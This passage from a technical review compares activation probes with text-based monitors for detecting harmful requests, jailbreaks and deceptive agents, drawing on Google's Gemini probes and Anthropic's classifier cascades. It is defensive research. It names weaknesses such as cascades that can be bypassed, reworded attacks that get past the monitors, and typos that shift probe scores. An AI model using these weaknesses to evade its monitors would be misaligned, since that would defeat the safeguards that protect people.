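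*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) also found little sign of private knowledge in the activations. Its probes looked for steps of reasoning about software security. They had no greater advantage over text classifiers on the model's own reasoning than on analyses written by another model. EleutherAI's *aletheia retrospective* on a lie-detection competition reports that monitors without access to hidden layers did much better than the researchers had expected, and calls the performance of probes "highly situational".

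### Cases where hidden layers did better

Other recent experiments favour the hidden layers, though some use weak baselines. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) studied AI agents that stop partway through a customer-service task without reporting an error. Measuring how far an agent's activations were from those of successful runs detected these failures with an AUROC of 0.787, compared with 0.716 for counting the agent's steps and 0.551 for a simple measure of how unusual the text was.

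The text measure's score depended heavily on which model wrote the customer's messages. In a separate comparison, it was 0.805 when GPT-4o played the customer and 0.547 when a different model did, while the activation score stayed near 0.8. A developer could have concluded that the activations were unnecessary or that they were far better than the text, depending on which model played the customer. The experiment also used a language model to judge whether each run had failed, but it did no better than guessing, so a more capable judge might have narrowed the gap.

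Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, used stronger baselines. They trained probes on about 153,000 true and false statements and used them to detect agents secretly pursuing a second task. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, against 0.977 for the best text monitor. The gap was much wider at a threshold allowing 1% false alarms. On the largest Qwen model they tested, the probe then caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the hidden steps than a monitor using the large open model Kimi K3. The text monitors saw the agents' actions but not their written reasoning, which would probably have helped.

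Hollinsworth and colleagues also found a task that no monitor can do from the conversation alone. They compared two models that each denied having a particular hidden goal. Only one was lying, because it had been trained to pursue that goal. A probe distinguished the two sets of denials with an AUROC of 0.995. Gao's equation does not rule this out, because it applies only when the observer has everything that went into the activations. Here that includes the models' different weights, which are not in the conversation.

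Even this does not always require hidden layers. Hollinsworth and colleagues also asked each model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no". Across eight models with hidden goals, this measure had a median AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the probe.

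## Google's probes for cyber misuse in Gemini

Google uses probes in the public versions of Gemini to detect requests for help with hacking. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes the designs that Google DeepMind researchers tried and the errors each one made. The researchers used probes mainly because having a language model as capable as Gemini check every request could double the cost of running the service.

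The team studied Gemini 2.5 Flash and monitored only what users send to it. The probe therefore predicts whether a request is harmful, not whether Gemini complies with it. They left monitoring Gemini's answers to future work.

### Turning a long text into one score

The probe reads one layer, halfway through the model. The simplest design scores each token *j* as *s*ⱼ = *w*·*x*ⱼ, where *x*ⱼ is the token's activation at that layer. Most of the team's designs first pass *x*ⱼ through a small neural network, which outputs a shorter list of numbers *y*ⱼ, and then compute *s*ⱼ = *v*·*y*ⱼ. Training sets *w*, *v* and the network's weights.

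A prompt of *n* tokens now has *n* scores, and the probe needs a rule for combining them. These are the main candidates:

| Rule | Score for the whole prompt |
|---|---|
| Mean | (1/*n*) Σⱼ *s*ⱼ |
| Attention-weighted mean | Σⱼ *a*ⱼ*s*ⱼ / Σⱼ *a*ⱼ, where *a*ⱼ = exp(*q*·*y*ⱼ) |
| Maximum | maxⱼ *s*ⱼ |
| Maximum over rolling windows | the highest attention-weighted mean of any ten consecutive tokens |

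The vector *q* is also learned, and lets the probe weight some tokens more than others. The team's designs usually have ten or twenty pairs of *q* and *v*, called heads, and add up their results.

To see how much the rule matters, suppose that every token of ordinary computer code scores −1, the probe raises an alarm above 0, and a prompt contains one harmful request of 20 tokens, each scoring 4. Suppose also that the attention-weighted probe gives each token of the request 148 times the weight of an ordinary token, which happens when *q*·*y*ⱼ is larger by 5.

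| Length of prompt | Mean | Attention-weighted mean | Maximum | Rolling windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 tokens | 1.50 | 3.97 | 4 | 4 |
| 10,000 tokens | −0.99 | 0.15 | 4 | 4 |
| 900,000 tokens | −1.00 | −0.98 | 4 | 4 |

Averaging over all tokens detects the harmful request in a short prompt but misses it in a long one. Attention weighting helps at 10,000 tokens, but 900,000 ordinary tokens outweigh 20 harmful ones even when each harmful token gets 148 times the weight of an ordinary one. Lowering the detection threshold would not make the average work, because the request shifts it by only about 0.0001 in the longest prompt, far less than the averages of harmless prompts would differ from one another.

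The maximum has the opposite weakness, since every extra token is another chance of a false alarm. If one ordinary token in a million scores 6, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens has a 59% chance of containing at least one, which would trigger an alarm. A rolling window that averages the same token equally with nine neighbours at −1 gives a score of −0.3, which is below the threshold. A rolling window usually raises an alarm only when several suspicious tokens are close together.

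None of these rules requires the probe to reread the text as it grows. For the attention-weighted mean *A*ₙ, the researchers derive the update

*A*ₙ₊₁ = *A*ₙ + β(*s*ₙ₊₁ − *A*ₙ),

where β is the new token's weight divided by the total weight so far. The probe has to store only the current average and the total weight for each head. For rolling windows it also has to remember the last few tokens' scores and weights, and the highest window so far.

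### Training on short texts and testing on different ones

Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, and the activations for a training set of such prompts do not fit in the memory of the processors that train the probes. Adding long texts to the training data required 22 times as much compute in Google's experiments, so the team wanted probes that could learn from short texts and still work on long ones. Their training set had 3,175 prompts, including 1,928 short attacks and only 41 attacks spread over several turns of conversation.

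Every test set differed from the training data in some way. The ordinary harmless prompts came from a different Google product. The researchers made the long harmless prompts by adding whole software repositories to coding questions, which brought their average length above 900,000 tokens. They also tested harmless questions about security, such as how the Equifax breach of 2017 happened, because these closely resemble attackers' requests. For the long attacks, they discarded 1,711 of 2,147 prompts because the requests in them matched ones in the training data.

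To choose thresholds and compare designs, the team combined the error rates *e*ᵢ on the different sets into one number:

error = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*e*ᵢ / Σᵢ *w*ᵢ

The weight *w*ᵢ is 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions. The researchers weight ordinary false alarms ten times as heavily as missed attacks because real attacks are rare. On short prompts, the team's selected probe caught about 91% of attacks and flagged about 0.7% of everything else. If 100 requests in a million were attacks, a probe with those rates would raise about 7,000 false alarms while catching 91 attacks, so only about one alarm in 78 would be real.

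Training starts from random weights, and different starts (seeds) give different probes. The team trained each design from 100 seeds and kept the probe with the lowest error on a separate validation set. This lowered the test error by 0.8 percentage points on average. The choice of design mattered much more. The typical linear probe that takes a mean had an error of 6.4%, compared with 2.5% for the typical probe of the best design.

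### How the designs compared

The table shows some of the results. The method in the second row keeps a running average that gives each new token half the weight, then uses the highest value the average reaches. Anthropic researchers had proposed this rule for long texts.

| Monitor | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Known jailbreaks missed | Rewritten attacks missed | Combined error |
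|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 99.13% | 0.5% | 70.48% | 47.56% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 1.73% | 13.55% | 2.95% | 14.15% | 8.63% |
| Attention probe | 87.88% | 0.0% | 2.40% | 43.39% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe, with a maximum in use | 0.0% | 43.97% | 0.8% | 3.94% | 21.93% |
| Rolling windows (the selected probe) | 3.03% | 1.23% | 2.41% | 42.46% | 2.64% |
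| Attention probe, trained on long texts too | 1.34% | 1.17% | 3.33% | 35.50% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 6.06% | 0.7% | 8.74% | 20.65% | 2.04% |

The first and third rows show the dilution described in the worked example. Both probes raised almost no alarms on long prompts, whether harmful or harmless. The researchers' results show that attention probes raise too few alarms on long texts, although they write at one point that these probes raise too many.

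When a maximum replaced the attention-weighted mean, the probe caught every long attack but also flagged 44% of the long harmless prompts. Training the probe with a maximum from the start reduced that share to about 8%, still far too many for a public service. Rolling windows were the best compromise among the probes trained only on short texts. Another version of that design had a slightly lower combined error, but the team didn't choose it because its results varied much more from seed to seed.

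A designer can thus fix the problem with long texts, either with a better rule or with more expensive training. Even the plain attention probe did as well as any other on a set of ordinary classification tasks with the open model Gemma-2-9B, where training and test data came from the same source. A developer who had tested only on such data would have had no reason to expect the probe to miss 88% of the long attacks.

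The monitor that missed the fewest rewritten attacks did so largely because it raised alarms so often. The selected probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash are easier to compare, since both had fairly low false alarm rates on ordinary prompts. The probe missed about half as many long attacks as Flash and about a quarter as many known jailbreaks. But it missed twice as many rewritten attacks. It also missed 26% of the attacks spread over several turns, while Flash missed 14%. This last result is not surprising, since the training data included only 41 such conversations.

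Flash had the lowest combined error of any single monitor, at 2.04%. The larger Gemini 2.5 Pro had 2.21%, and the probe that the researchers say outperformed every language model had 2.50%. These results better support their more modest claim that the best probes are comparable to these models. The team tried eight other sets of instructions for the judge, and none produced both fewer misses and fewer false alarms than the original, so poor instructions do not seem to have skewed the comparison.

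The combined errors match a weight of 2 for missed attacks, not the stated 5. With a weight of 5, the selected probe's error would be about 4.2% and Flash's about 3.1%, so Flash would still come first. The separate error rates in the table do not depend on the weights.

The researchers also searched for probe designs with AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the versions that score best. It started from an attention probe, tried about 2,500 designs, and arrived at a form of the maximum without being told about it. The final design had a combined error of 2.53%, which was not statistically distinguishable from the selected probe's. Because the search used some long texts to score candidates, this design's success on long texts is weaker evidence that a probe can handle them without any being used in its development.

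Alfano and colleagues handled long texts differently in their probe for Beam. A small recurrent network updates a fixed-size memory at each token, so the score can depend on anything earlier in the conversation. They tested it on 3,217 harmless coding sessions, some as long as a million tokens. At a threshold meant to flag 5% of conversations, the probe flagged 0.56% of these sessions, compared with 1.62% for a probe with attention weighting similar to Google's. But both their probe and the text monitors became less accurate as conversations grew longer, so a better rule for combining scores may not solve the whole problem.

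Google's training data has one label for each whole text, while Alfano and colleagues labelled over a million separate passages. When they trained the same design both ways, passage labels made it better at finding where the harm was, and whole-conversation labels made it better at telling whether a conversation contained any harm. Google uses its probes for the second task, so whole-text labels may suit them, but a monitor that has to interrupt an answer at the right moment would need finer-grained labels.

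### Sending uncertain cases to a language model

The team got its lowest error by combining a probe with a language model in a *cascade*. The probe scores every request. The system treats a request as harmless if its score is below a lower threshold τ₁, and as harmful if its score is above an upper threshold τ₂. Only the requests in between go to the language model, whose answer is final. In the setting with the lowest error, about 8% of requests went to Gemini 2.5 Flash.

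Nearly all of the remaining cost comes from the language model, because the researchers estimate that a probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. If judging one request with Flash costs one unit, monitoring a million requests with Flash alone costs a million units. In a cascade that sends 8% of them to Flash, the probe costs at most 100 units and Flash costs 80,000. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers estimate that about 3% of requests are sent on and that a cascade costs roughly a fiftieth as much as Flash alone. These figures do not agree, but any of them would save more than 90% of the cost if the uncertain requests are of ordinary length.

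A probe can also slow a model for reasons other than the added arithmetic. When Alfano and colleagues ran their probe on the same processors as the model, with 64 simultaneous users, output fell by 4.8% and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Part of the delay came from holding back each token until the probe had scored it.

The cascade had a lower error than Flash alone, and sending more requests to Flash beyond the best point made the results worse. This can happen because the probe is sometimes right with high confidence where Flash is wrong. The comparison also directly, though only partly, measures what the probe adds to a text judge. The evidence is not strong, because the uncertainty ranges of most settings overlap and the researchers drew the published curve by trying different thresholds on the test data, which tends to make the best point look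 better than it is. They consider this harmless because they tried few settings.

Cascades with Flash as the judge did better than those with the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro at every level of cost, even though the team did not count the cost of Pro's reasoning text.

An attack that gets the probe's score below τ₁ defeats the whole cascade, because the language model never receives a request that the probe confidently scores as harmless. This weakness is not visible in the cascade's average error. The paper gives one combined error for each cascade and no separate rates for jailbreaks or rewritten attacks, so it is unclear how many of the rewritten attacks that the probe missed would have reached Flash.

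### Adaptive attacks and the decision to deploy

The team produced the rewritten attacks by having Gemini 2.5 Pro reword harmful requests. Rewording can make a request harmless, in which case a monitor should ignore it. An automated judge therefore compared the answers to the reworded requests with answers to the originals from a version of Gemini without safety training, and the team counted a reworded request only if its answer was at least as harmful.

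The researchers call this set "adaptive red teaming", but in the final version the rewriting model made only one attempt and received no feedback from the monitor. An earlier version provided feedback over several rounds, with no clear advantage over independent attempts. This may be due more to the rewriting model's limits than to the monitor's strength. The 42% miss rate is best read as a minimum for what a determined adversary could achieve.

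The researchers similarly conclude that their techniques "do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive adversarial attacks", and they cite other work arguing that such a reduction is extremely difficult and perhaps impossible.

Google's researchers argue for deploying probes anyway because the alternatives also have weaknesses. Training a model to refuse harmful requests is not reliable enough by itself. Judging every request with a language model costs thousands of times more than using a probe, and it still missed a fifth of the rewritten attacks. Most harmful requests also may not come from people who have studied the monitor, and the selected probe caught 91% of plain, short attacks.

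The researchers also see monitoring of single requests as a supplement to measures aimed at users. If a probe misses 42% of attacks independently, the chance that it misses all of ten attacks from one account is about 0.02%, so a company that reviews accounts after an alarm would catch nearly everyone who kept trying. But a real adversary's attempts are not independent, because someone who finds a wording that the probe misses can reuse it, which removes most of the benefit of counting alarms.

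False alarms are also unevenly distributed. The selected probe flagged 6.7% of short, harmless security questions, about half as many as Flash did, and 11.5% of harmless security conversations. If the errors are independent, a professional who asks ten of the short questions has about a 50% chance of setting off at least one alarm. The low weight of 2 given to these errors reflects a decision to accept them.

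Zorz (2026), in *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws*, reports that Google has since offered some of these professionals a way around the problem by giving its newer model first to trusted cyber defenders, without the usual cyber guardrails. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) lists this kind of trusted access alongside safeguards that run while the model is in use, monitoring after launch and action against accounts. The report also includes separate tests of how well the cyber safeguards cover known harms and how well they withstand adversaries. The error rates given here are for probes trained on Gemini 2.5 Flash and may not hold for Gemini 4.

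## Anthropic's probes against jailbreaks of Claude

Anthropic tested a probe more severely than Google, which tested its probes with attacks that a language model had rewritten once, without feedback. People competing for bounties spent more than 1,700 hours trying to make Claude give detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and they found one serious weakness. This is the strongest evidence so far that a summary of hidden layers can help against determined human adversaries. But the probe worked together with a text monitor, and the test doesn't show how much each contributed.

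The system developed from Constitutional Classifiers, language models that Anthropic trained to block dangerous conversations using synthetic examples based on a set of written rules. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. It also added 23.7% to computing costs and made Claude refuse a further 0.38% of harmless requests.

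### Cheaper monitors for biological weapons

In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues looked for a less compute-intensive way to detect requests for help with biological weapons. They trained monitors on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them harmful. The harmful test prompts were about 4,000 disguised versions of a fixed set of dangerous questions and 2,500 prompts that human testers had used to get harmful answers from Claude.

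Anthropic's researchers compared probes with dedicated classifiers, which they made by fine-tuning smaller Claude models. The costs in the table are illustrative, because Anthropic keeps the details of its models secret.

| Monitor | Cost, as a share of running the main model | Dedicated classifiers with similar performance |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the mean activation | 0.1% | Worse than the smallest, which cost 0.6% |
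| Probe with a running average | 0.1% | Between those costing 2% and 9% |
| Probe after an added question about harm | 3% | Between those costing 2% and 9% |
| Main model with its last layer retrained | 4.25% | About the same as one costing 25% |

The first two probes differ only in how they combine token scores at inference time. The second takes the highest value of a running average of the scores, a rule that Google later tested on long prompts.

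Cunningham and colleagues measured performance by averaging the detection rate over false alarm rates from 0.1% to 10%, giving the range from 0.1% to 1% as much weight as the range from 1% to 10%. A public service has to operate in the lower range, which would make up less than 1% of the score in an ordinary AUROC.

The retrained layer matched some dedicated classifiers on the real test but did much worse than they did on synthetic data similar to its training set. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that activations from a larger model generalise better to unfamiliar attacks.

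Anthropic's researchers also tried cascades of the kind Google later used, with their most compute-intensive classifier as the second stage. Using a probe or a retrained layer as the first stage reduced compute more than tenfold without a significant loss of performance.

None of these attacks was adaptive. The human testers had attacked other Claude models without knowing about these monitors. Cunningham and colleagues warned that probes might do worse than separate classifiers under direct attack, partly because a probe depends on the model that the adversary is manipulating.

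### Judging an answer before it is finished

The system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* reads Claude's answer together with the prompt, because testers had found ways past monitors that judged the two separately. It has to decide at every token whether to stop the answer, but each training example has only one label for the whole exchange, which doesn't show where the harmful part begins.

The probe joins the activations of all layers at token *t* into one long list, ψₜ, and computes the score *z*ₜ = *w*·ψₜ + *b*. During training, it averages the scores of the last *M* tokens:

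z̄ₜ = (*z*ₜ + *z*ₜ₋₁ + … + *z*ₜ₋*ₘ*₊₁) / *M*, where *m* = *M* = 16.

Like Google's rolling windows, this makes a single unusually high score less likely to trigger an alarm. In use, the probe replaces the window with a running average.

Training then adjusts *w* and *b* to reduce a weighted loss. The loss at each token, ℓₜ, is −log of the probability that the probe gave to the correct label, where the probability of "harmful" is 1/(1 + exp(−z̄ₜ)). The total is

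*L* = Σₜ *a*ₜℓₜ, with *a*ₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(z̄ⱼ/τ).

The weights *a*ₜ add up to 1 and are largest where the probe's score for harm is highest. The constant τ controls how strongly they concentrate there, and the researchers set it to 1.

Suppose that an exchange has 100 smoothed scores, 90 of them at −3 and ten at 3. The ten high scores get 98% of the weight, which changes the loss as follows:

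| Correct label | Loss with equal weights | Loss with the weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2.75 | 0.11 |
| Harmless | 0.35 | 2.98 |

If the exchange is harmful, equal weights penalise the probe for giving low scores to the 90 tokens before the harm appears, even though those tokens may be innocent. The weighting barely penalises those scores. If the exchange is harmless, the weighting heavily penalises the ten high scores. This suits a monitor that stops an answer at its first alarm, because a single false alarm would cut off a harmless answer.

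The researchers tested these choices on about 7,000 exchanges from human testers whose work they had not used to train any classifier. They set each monitor's threshold to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chats. Smoothing and weighting each reduced the number of successful attacks, and using both worked best. Windows much shorter or longer than 16 tokens did worse.

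Reading every layer also helped, since the full probe missed about 1.4% of attacks and every version with fewer layers missed more. The full probe did better than a small text classifier and almost as well as one about three times that size, which the researchers had fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. However, it raised more false alarms on harmless scientific requests. The 1.4% may also be too low, because the test counted an attack as stopped if the alarm came at any point in the answer, even after some of the harmful content had appeared.

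### Monitors that make different mistakes

Suppose that two monitors each miss 10% of attacks and that either can block an answer. If their errors are independent, both miss only 1% of attacks. If they miss exactly the same attacks, the figure stays at 10%. Between these extremes, the share that both miss is

0.1 × 0.1 + ρ × 0.1 × 0.9,

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. A correlation of only 0.3 raises the share from 1% to 3.7%.

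In a cascade, independence between the stages increases missed attacks, because both stages must raise an alarm before the system blocks anything. Two independent stages that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss 19%. But independence also reduces false alarms, since both stages must wrongly flag a harmless request before the system refuses it. Cunningham and colleagues thought this was why some of their cascades did slightly better than the most compute-intensive classifier alone.

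Anthropic's final system reduces the problem of missed attacks by giving the first stage a low threshold. The probe reads everything and passes on about 5.5% of traffic, of which the system refuses fewer than one exchange in 100. For the exchanges passed on, it combines the scores of the probe and the Haiku-based classifier:

*z* = 0.55 × *z*(probe) + 0.45 × *z*(classifier).

A high harm score from one monitor can therefore outweigh a slightly low score from the other. But as in Google's cascade, an attack that the first stage scores as harmless never reaches the second stage.

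When the researchers compared how the monitors ranked the same jailbreak attempts, the probe and the Haiku-based classifier agreed less than the two text classifiers did. A weighted average of the probe's and the Haiku-based classifier's scores stopped substantially more attacks than either monitor alone, while averaging the two text classifiers' scores helped only modestly. The researchers chose the weights that worked best on the test data, which favours the combinations, but equal weights did nearly as well for the probe and the Haiku-based classifier.

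This is direct evidence of incremental value, which the audit of driving models tested for and did not find. But it applies to a text monitor much smaller than Claude Sonnet 4, whose activations the probe used. The probe might add less to a text monitor as capable as Sonnet 4.

The experiment also doesn't show that the monitors' errors are independent. Two monitors can rank most attacks differently and still miss the same few, which are the ones an adversary would look for. The paper does not report how many attacks both missed. Even so, an attack that fools both monitors should be harder to find than one that fools either.

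### What the bounty hunters found

The testers tried to get the protected model to give detailed answers to eight questions about weapons. They could earn up to $35,000 for a *universal jailbreak*, a single strategy that works across many questions. The researchers counted a strategy as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model.

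The table compares four systems. The oldest is Anthropic's later version of the original design, with separate classifiers for prompts and answers. The second uses one larger text classifier for the whole exchange, and the third is a cascade of two text classifiers.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per million attempts | Real traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
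|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One text classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Text cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to jailbreak the final system. The one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find, and nobody found a strategy that got the model to answer all eight questions in enough detail. Testers had found four such strategies against the oldest system, after an average of 27 hours each.

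The final system uses over 40 times less compute than the single text classifier, but the probe accounts for only part of this reduction. The text cascade, with newer models and more efficient software, had already cut compute by a factor of 5.4. Its first stage used 77% of the remaining compute, so replacing that stage with a probe that needs almost none leaves 23%. Passing on 5.5% of traffic instead of about 10% lowers this to about 13%, an eightfold reduction from the text cascade.

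Anthropic reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% with the original system to 0.05%. Compared with the later version of that system in the table, the drop is about a third, and the two systems in between refused even less. The 0.05% is a share of all requests in a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, during which the safeguard ran in the background. The paper does not report how many of the refusals were mistaken.

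The evidence that the probe improved robustness is weaker than the evidence that it saved money. One vulnerability is too few to estimate a rate precisely. If the final system were as vulnerable as the text cascade, 198,000 independent attempts would reveal at most one vulnerability about half the time. Even at the oldest system's rate, this would happen about 12% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, so the uncertainty is probably greater.

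The systems also differed in the model they protected, which was Claude Opus 4 for the text cascade and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the final system. Nobody ran the same contest against the probe alone or against the final system without the probe. The results support combining a probe with a text classifier, and show that a probe can replace a compute-heavy first stage without an obvious loss of robustness.

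A bounty programme can also miss attacks that other people would find. Against the text cascade, testers in the programme found no strategy that drew detailed enough answers to all eight questions, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and substantial effort.

Anthropic argues that probes are harder to fool because an attacker can manipulate Claude's output more easily than its internal representations. The contest did not test this claim. Bailey and colleagues found inputs that evaded activation probes on other models, and Cunningham and colleagues had thought probes might be the weaker option.

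### The safeguard in later models

According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, the company had learned of no publicly known universal jailbreak for its chemical and biological safeguards since it launched upgraded classifiers in May 2025. Over 100 people a month on average were trying to find one, for bounties of up to $45,000. Bounty hunters and outside testers did find jailbreaks privately, and Anthropic had fixed all but the most recent, though more slowly than it had hoped. It changed the classifiers repeatedly during this period, so the record reflects a series of systems and not the probe design alone.

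American and British government testers also broke an earlier version of Anthropic's safeguards. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes the universal jailbreak they found and Anthropic's response, which went beyond patching that one attack.

Anthropic has since extended the design to hacking. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, describes the same two stages. Anthropic added attacks from automated testers to the training data and gave extra weight to long tasks carried out by agents.

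Opus 5 uses largely the same cyber safeguards as Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June. Within days, researchers at Amazon reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The American government responded with export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for over two weeks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that a retrained classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic considers the breach minor because weaker models could find the same software flaws. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 by the end of June. For the later Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports no evidence of a jailbreak in its most severe category.

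Some of this protection comes from accepting more false alarms. Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's cyber classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, and the retrained classifier interrupts ordinary coding more often. Fable 5's biology safeguards were also too strict. When they flag a conversation, a less capable model takes it over. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update cut these switches by about 85%, with the largest benefit for everyday questions about health and education. Newer models may therefore not match the 0.05% refusal rate measured on Sonnet 4.5.

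A safeguard also has to be running. *Constitutional Classifiers++* notes that software faults can let attackers bypass even a perfect classifier. In August, Anthropic disclosed that its biological-weapons filters had been off for about 133 million conversations with contractors over eleven months, as reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

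## Typos and rounding errors: harmless changes that move the summary

A summary is also faulty if it changes while the model's decision stays the same. A misspelt word or a software update can be enough to cause this. The monitor can then raise a false alarm, or miss a harmful request even though nobody was trying to evade it.

### Typing errors

David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, studied how typos affect three open models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. They first checked that the models still understood misspelt text. Each model answered 50 ordinary and 50 harmful prompts in three versions: clean, with a few typos, and with a typo in every second word. Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared the answers and judged that the model had read the misspelt prompt as the same request in 94.6% of 594 pairs. For example, when asked for the capital of "Crance", Llama guessed that the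 user meant France and answered Paris.

The answers matched in substance less often, in 76.6% of pairs. That share ranged from 82% to 96% with a few typos, depending on the model and the kind of prompt, and from 50% to 76% with a typo in every second word. In 27 of the 294 pairs with harmful prompts, the model switched between refusing and complying. Because heavy misspelling can change the model's decision, lighter typos are the fairer test of whether a summary moves when it shouldn't.

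The researchers replaced single letters with their neighbours on the keyboard and measured how the activations changed. The activation at the altered token kept its length but turned by 43° to 56° on average, depending on the model and layer. By comparison, the last-token activations of two unrelated prompts to Llama are typically about 35° apart. An activation of length *R* that turns by an angle θ moves a distance of 2*R* sin(θ/2), which is 0.85*R* for a turn of 50°. A linear probe's score can change by at most this distance times the length of its weight vector *w*.

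The disturbance fell below 15% of its original size within about ten tokens in all three models. A typo ten tokens before the end of a message to Llama turned the last token's activation by only 4.7°, a distance of 0.08*R*. Errors at the very end had larger effects because there were no later tokens over which the disturbance could fade. Replacing the final question mark with a full stop turned the last activation by 7.9°, and replacing it with a slash turned it by 26.4°.

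A probe that reads only the last token is therefore vulnerable to small errors near the end of a message. David and colleagues trained several probes on Llama to separate malicious messages from harmless ones, using 168,440 examples from 29 public datasets. They then added about three errors to each test message, mostly near the end, such as a wrong letter in the last word or a missing full stop. At a 1% false alarm rate, the share of malicious messages caught by a linear probe on the last token fell from 97.4% to 85.4%, while its AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993. The 85.4% was measured after resetting the threshold for the misspelt messages, so resetting it cannot recover the loss. Most malicious messages kept nearly the same score, but the scores of one in twenty fell by about 0.5 on the probe's scale from 0 to 1.

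The table shows how many percentage points of detection each probe lost, again with 1% false alarms.

| Probe | A few typos, mostly near the end | A typo in every second word |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, last token | 12.0 | 6.9 |
| Linear, average of last 16 tokens | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| Neural network, average of all tokens | 0.3 | 16.8 |
| Attention-weighted mean of all tokens | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| Maximum over all tokens | 0.5 | 3.9 |

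A more powerful classifier did not help by itself. A small neural network applied to the last token lost 12.5 points. Using more tokens helped, but a plain average over the whole message failed when typos were everywhere, as it had on Google's long prompts. Google's and Anthropic's probes combine scores from many tokens, so a few typos should affect them less than they affect a last-token probe, although David and colleagues tested neither system.

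### Reading the activations later

Because the typo's effect fades with distance, a simple repair is to read the activations further from it. David and colleagues add about 30 tokens of neutral text after the user's message, read the probe at the end of that text, and discard the text before the model answers. A linear probe trained to read there caught 99.3% of malicious messages without typos and 98.7% of those with a few. Training the original last-token probe on misspelt examples worked less well; it reached 93.8% on the misspelt messages.

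The extra text takes less than 4 milliseconds to process for a single request. With 32 requests at once, it adds between 71 and 135 milliseconds. For short messages, that makes processing the prompt about a third slower.

The repair looks weaker on unfamiliar data. When the researchers tested the probes on a dataset left out of training, the original last-token probe detected an average of 38.9% of malicious messages without typos, and the repaired probe detected 47.2%. Typos lowered detection by 4.5 points for the repaired probe and 3.5 points for the original. Reading later still improved detection overall, but it no longer protected against typos, and the change of dataset reduced detection far more than typos had.

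Rewording, like a typo, can change text without changing its meaning. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) describes a similar weakness to rewording in probes that separate true statements from false ones.

### Rounding errors

A summary can move even when the input stays the same. Computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change a sum. With three significant digits, adding 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gives 100, because each 0.4 is lost to rounding. Adding the two small numbers first gives 101. The order in which a graphics processor adds numbers can depend on its *batch size*, the number of requests it handles together, so the same prompt can produce slightly different activations depending on how busy the service is.

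Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, measured how batch size and number format affect 768 probes on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B. The probes classified film reviews as positive or negative and text messages as spam or not. Khatri tested batch sizes of 4, 8 and 16, and compared 32-bit numbers with two 16-bit formats, float16 and bfloat16. Bfloat16 can represent larger numbers than float16 but rounds them eight times as coarsely.

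In bfloat16, changing the batch size typically moved a prompt's activations by 0.5% to 1.3% of their length. In float16, activations moved about an eighth as far for the two models that could run in it. With 32-bit numbers, Llama's and Qwen's prompt activations were almost always identical across batch sizes, to the last digit.

Movements of this size hardly affect a probe that reads the prompt. Across all changes in batch size and format, 0.076% of verdicts changed, or about one in 1,300. The probes' scores before and after the changes had a correlation of 1.000.

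Probes that read the model's answer changed their verdicts more often, in 2.76% of cases at the twentieth generated token, where the correlation between scores was 0.96. Nearly all the changes came from cases in which the model had written different text. The verdict changed in 12.9% of those cases, compared with 0.15% of cases where the text was the same. A language model chooses each token by comparing scores for its whole vocabulary, so when two candidates are almost tied, a rounding error can change which one is chosen. Changing the batch size in bfloat16 changed the first generated token for 2.1% of inputs, and by the twentieth token a quarter of the answers differed.

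The type of probe made little difference. On generated tokens, accuracy moved by an average of 0.33 percentage points for linear probes, 0.24 for networks with one hidden layer, and 0.28 for networks with three. Changes in accuracy don't reflect most of the changed verdicts, because new errors and corrected errors cancel out. At the twentieth token, accuracy moved by about 0.3 points, but 2.76% of verdicts changed, 6,671 in one direction and 6,813 in the other.

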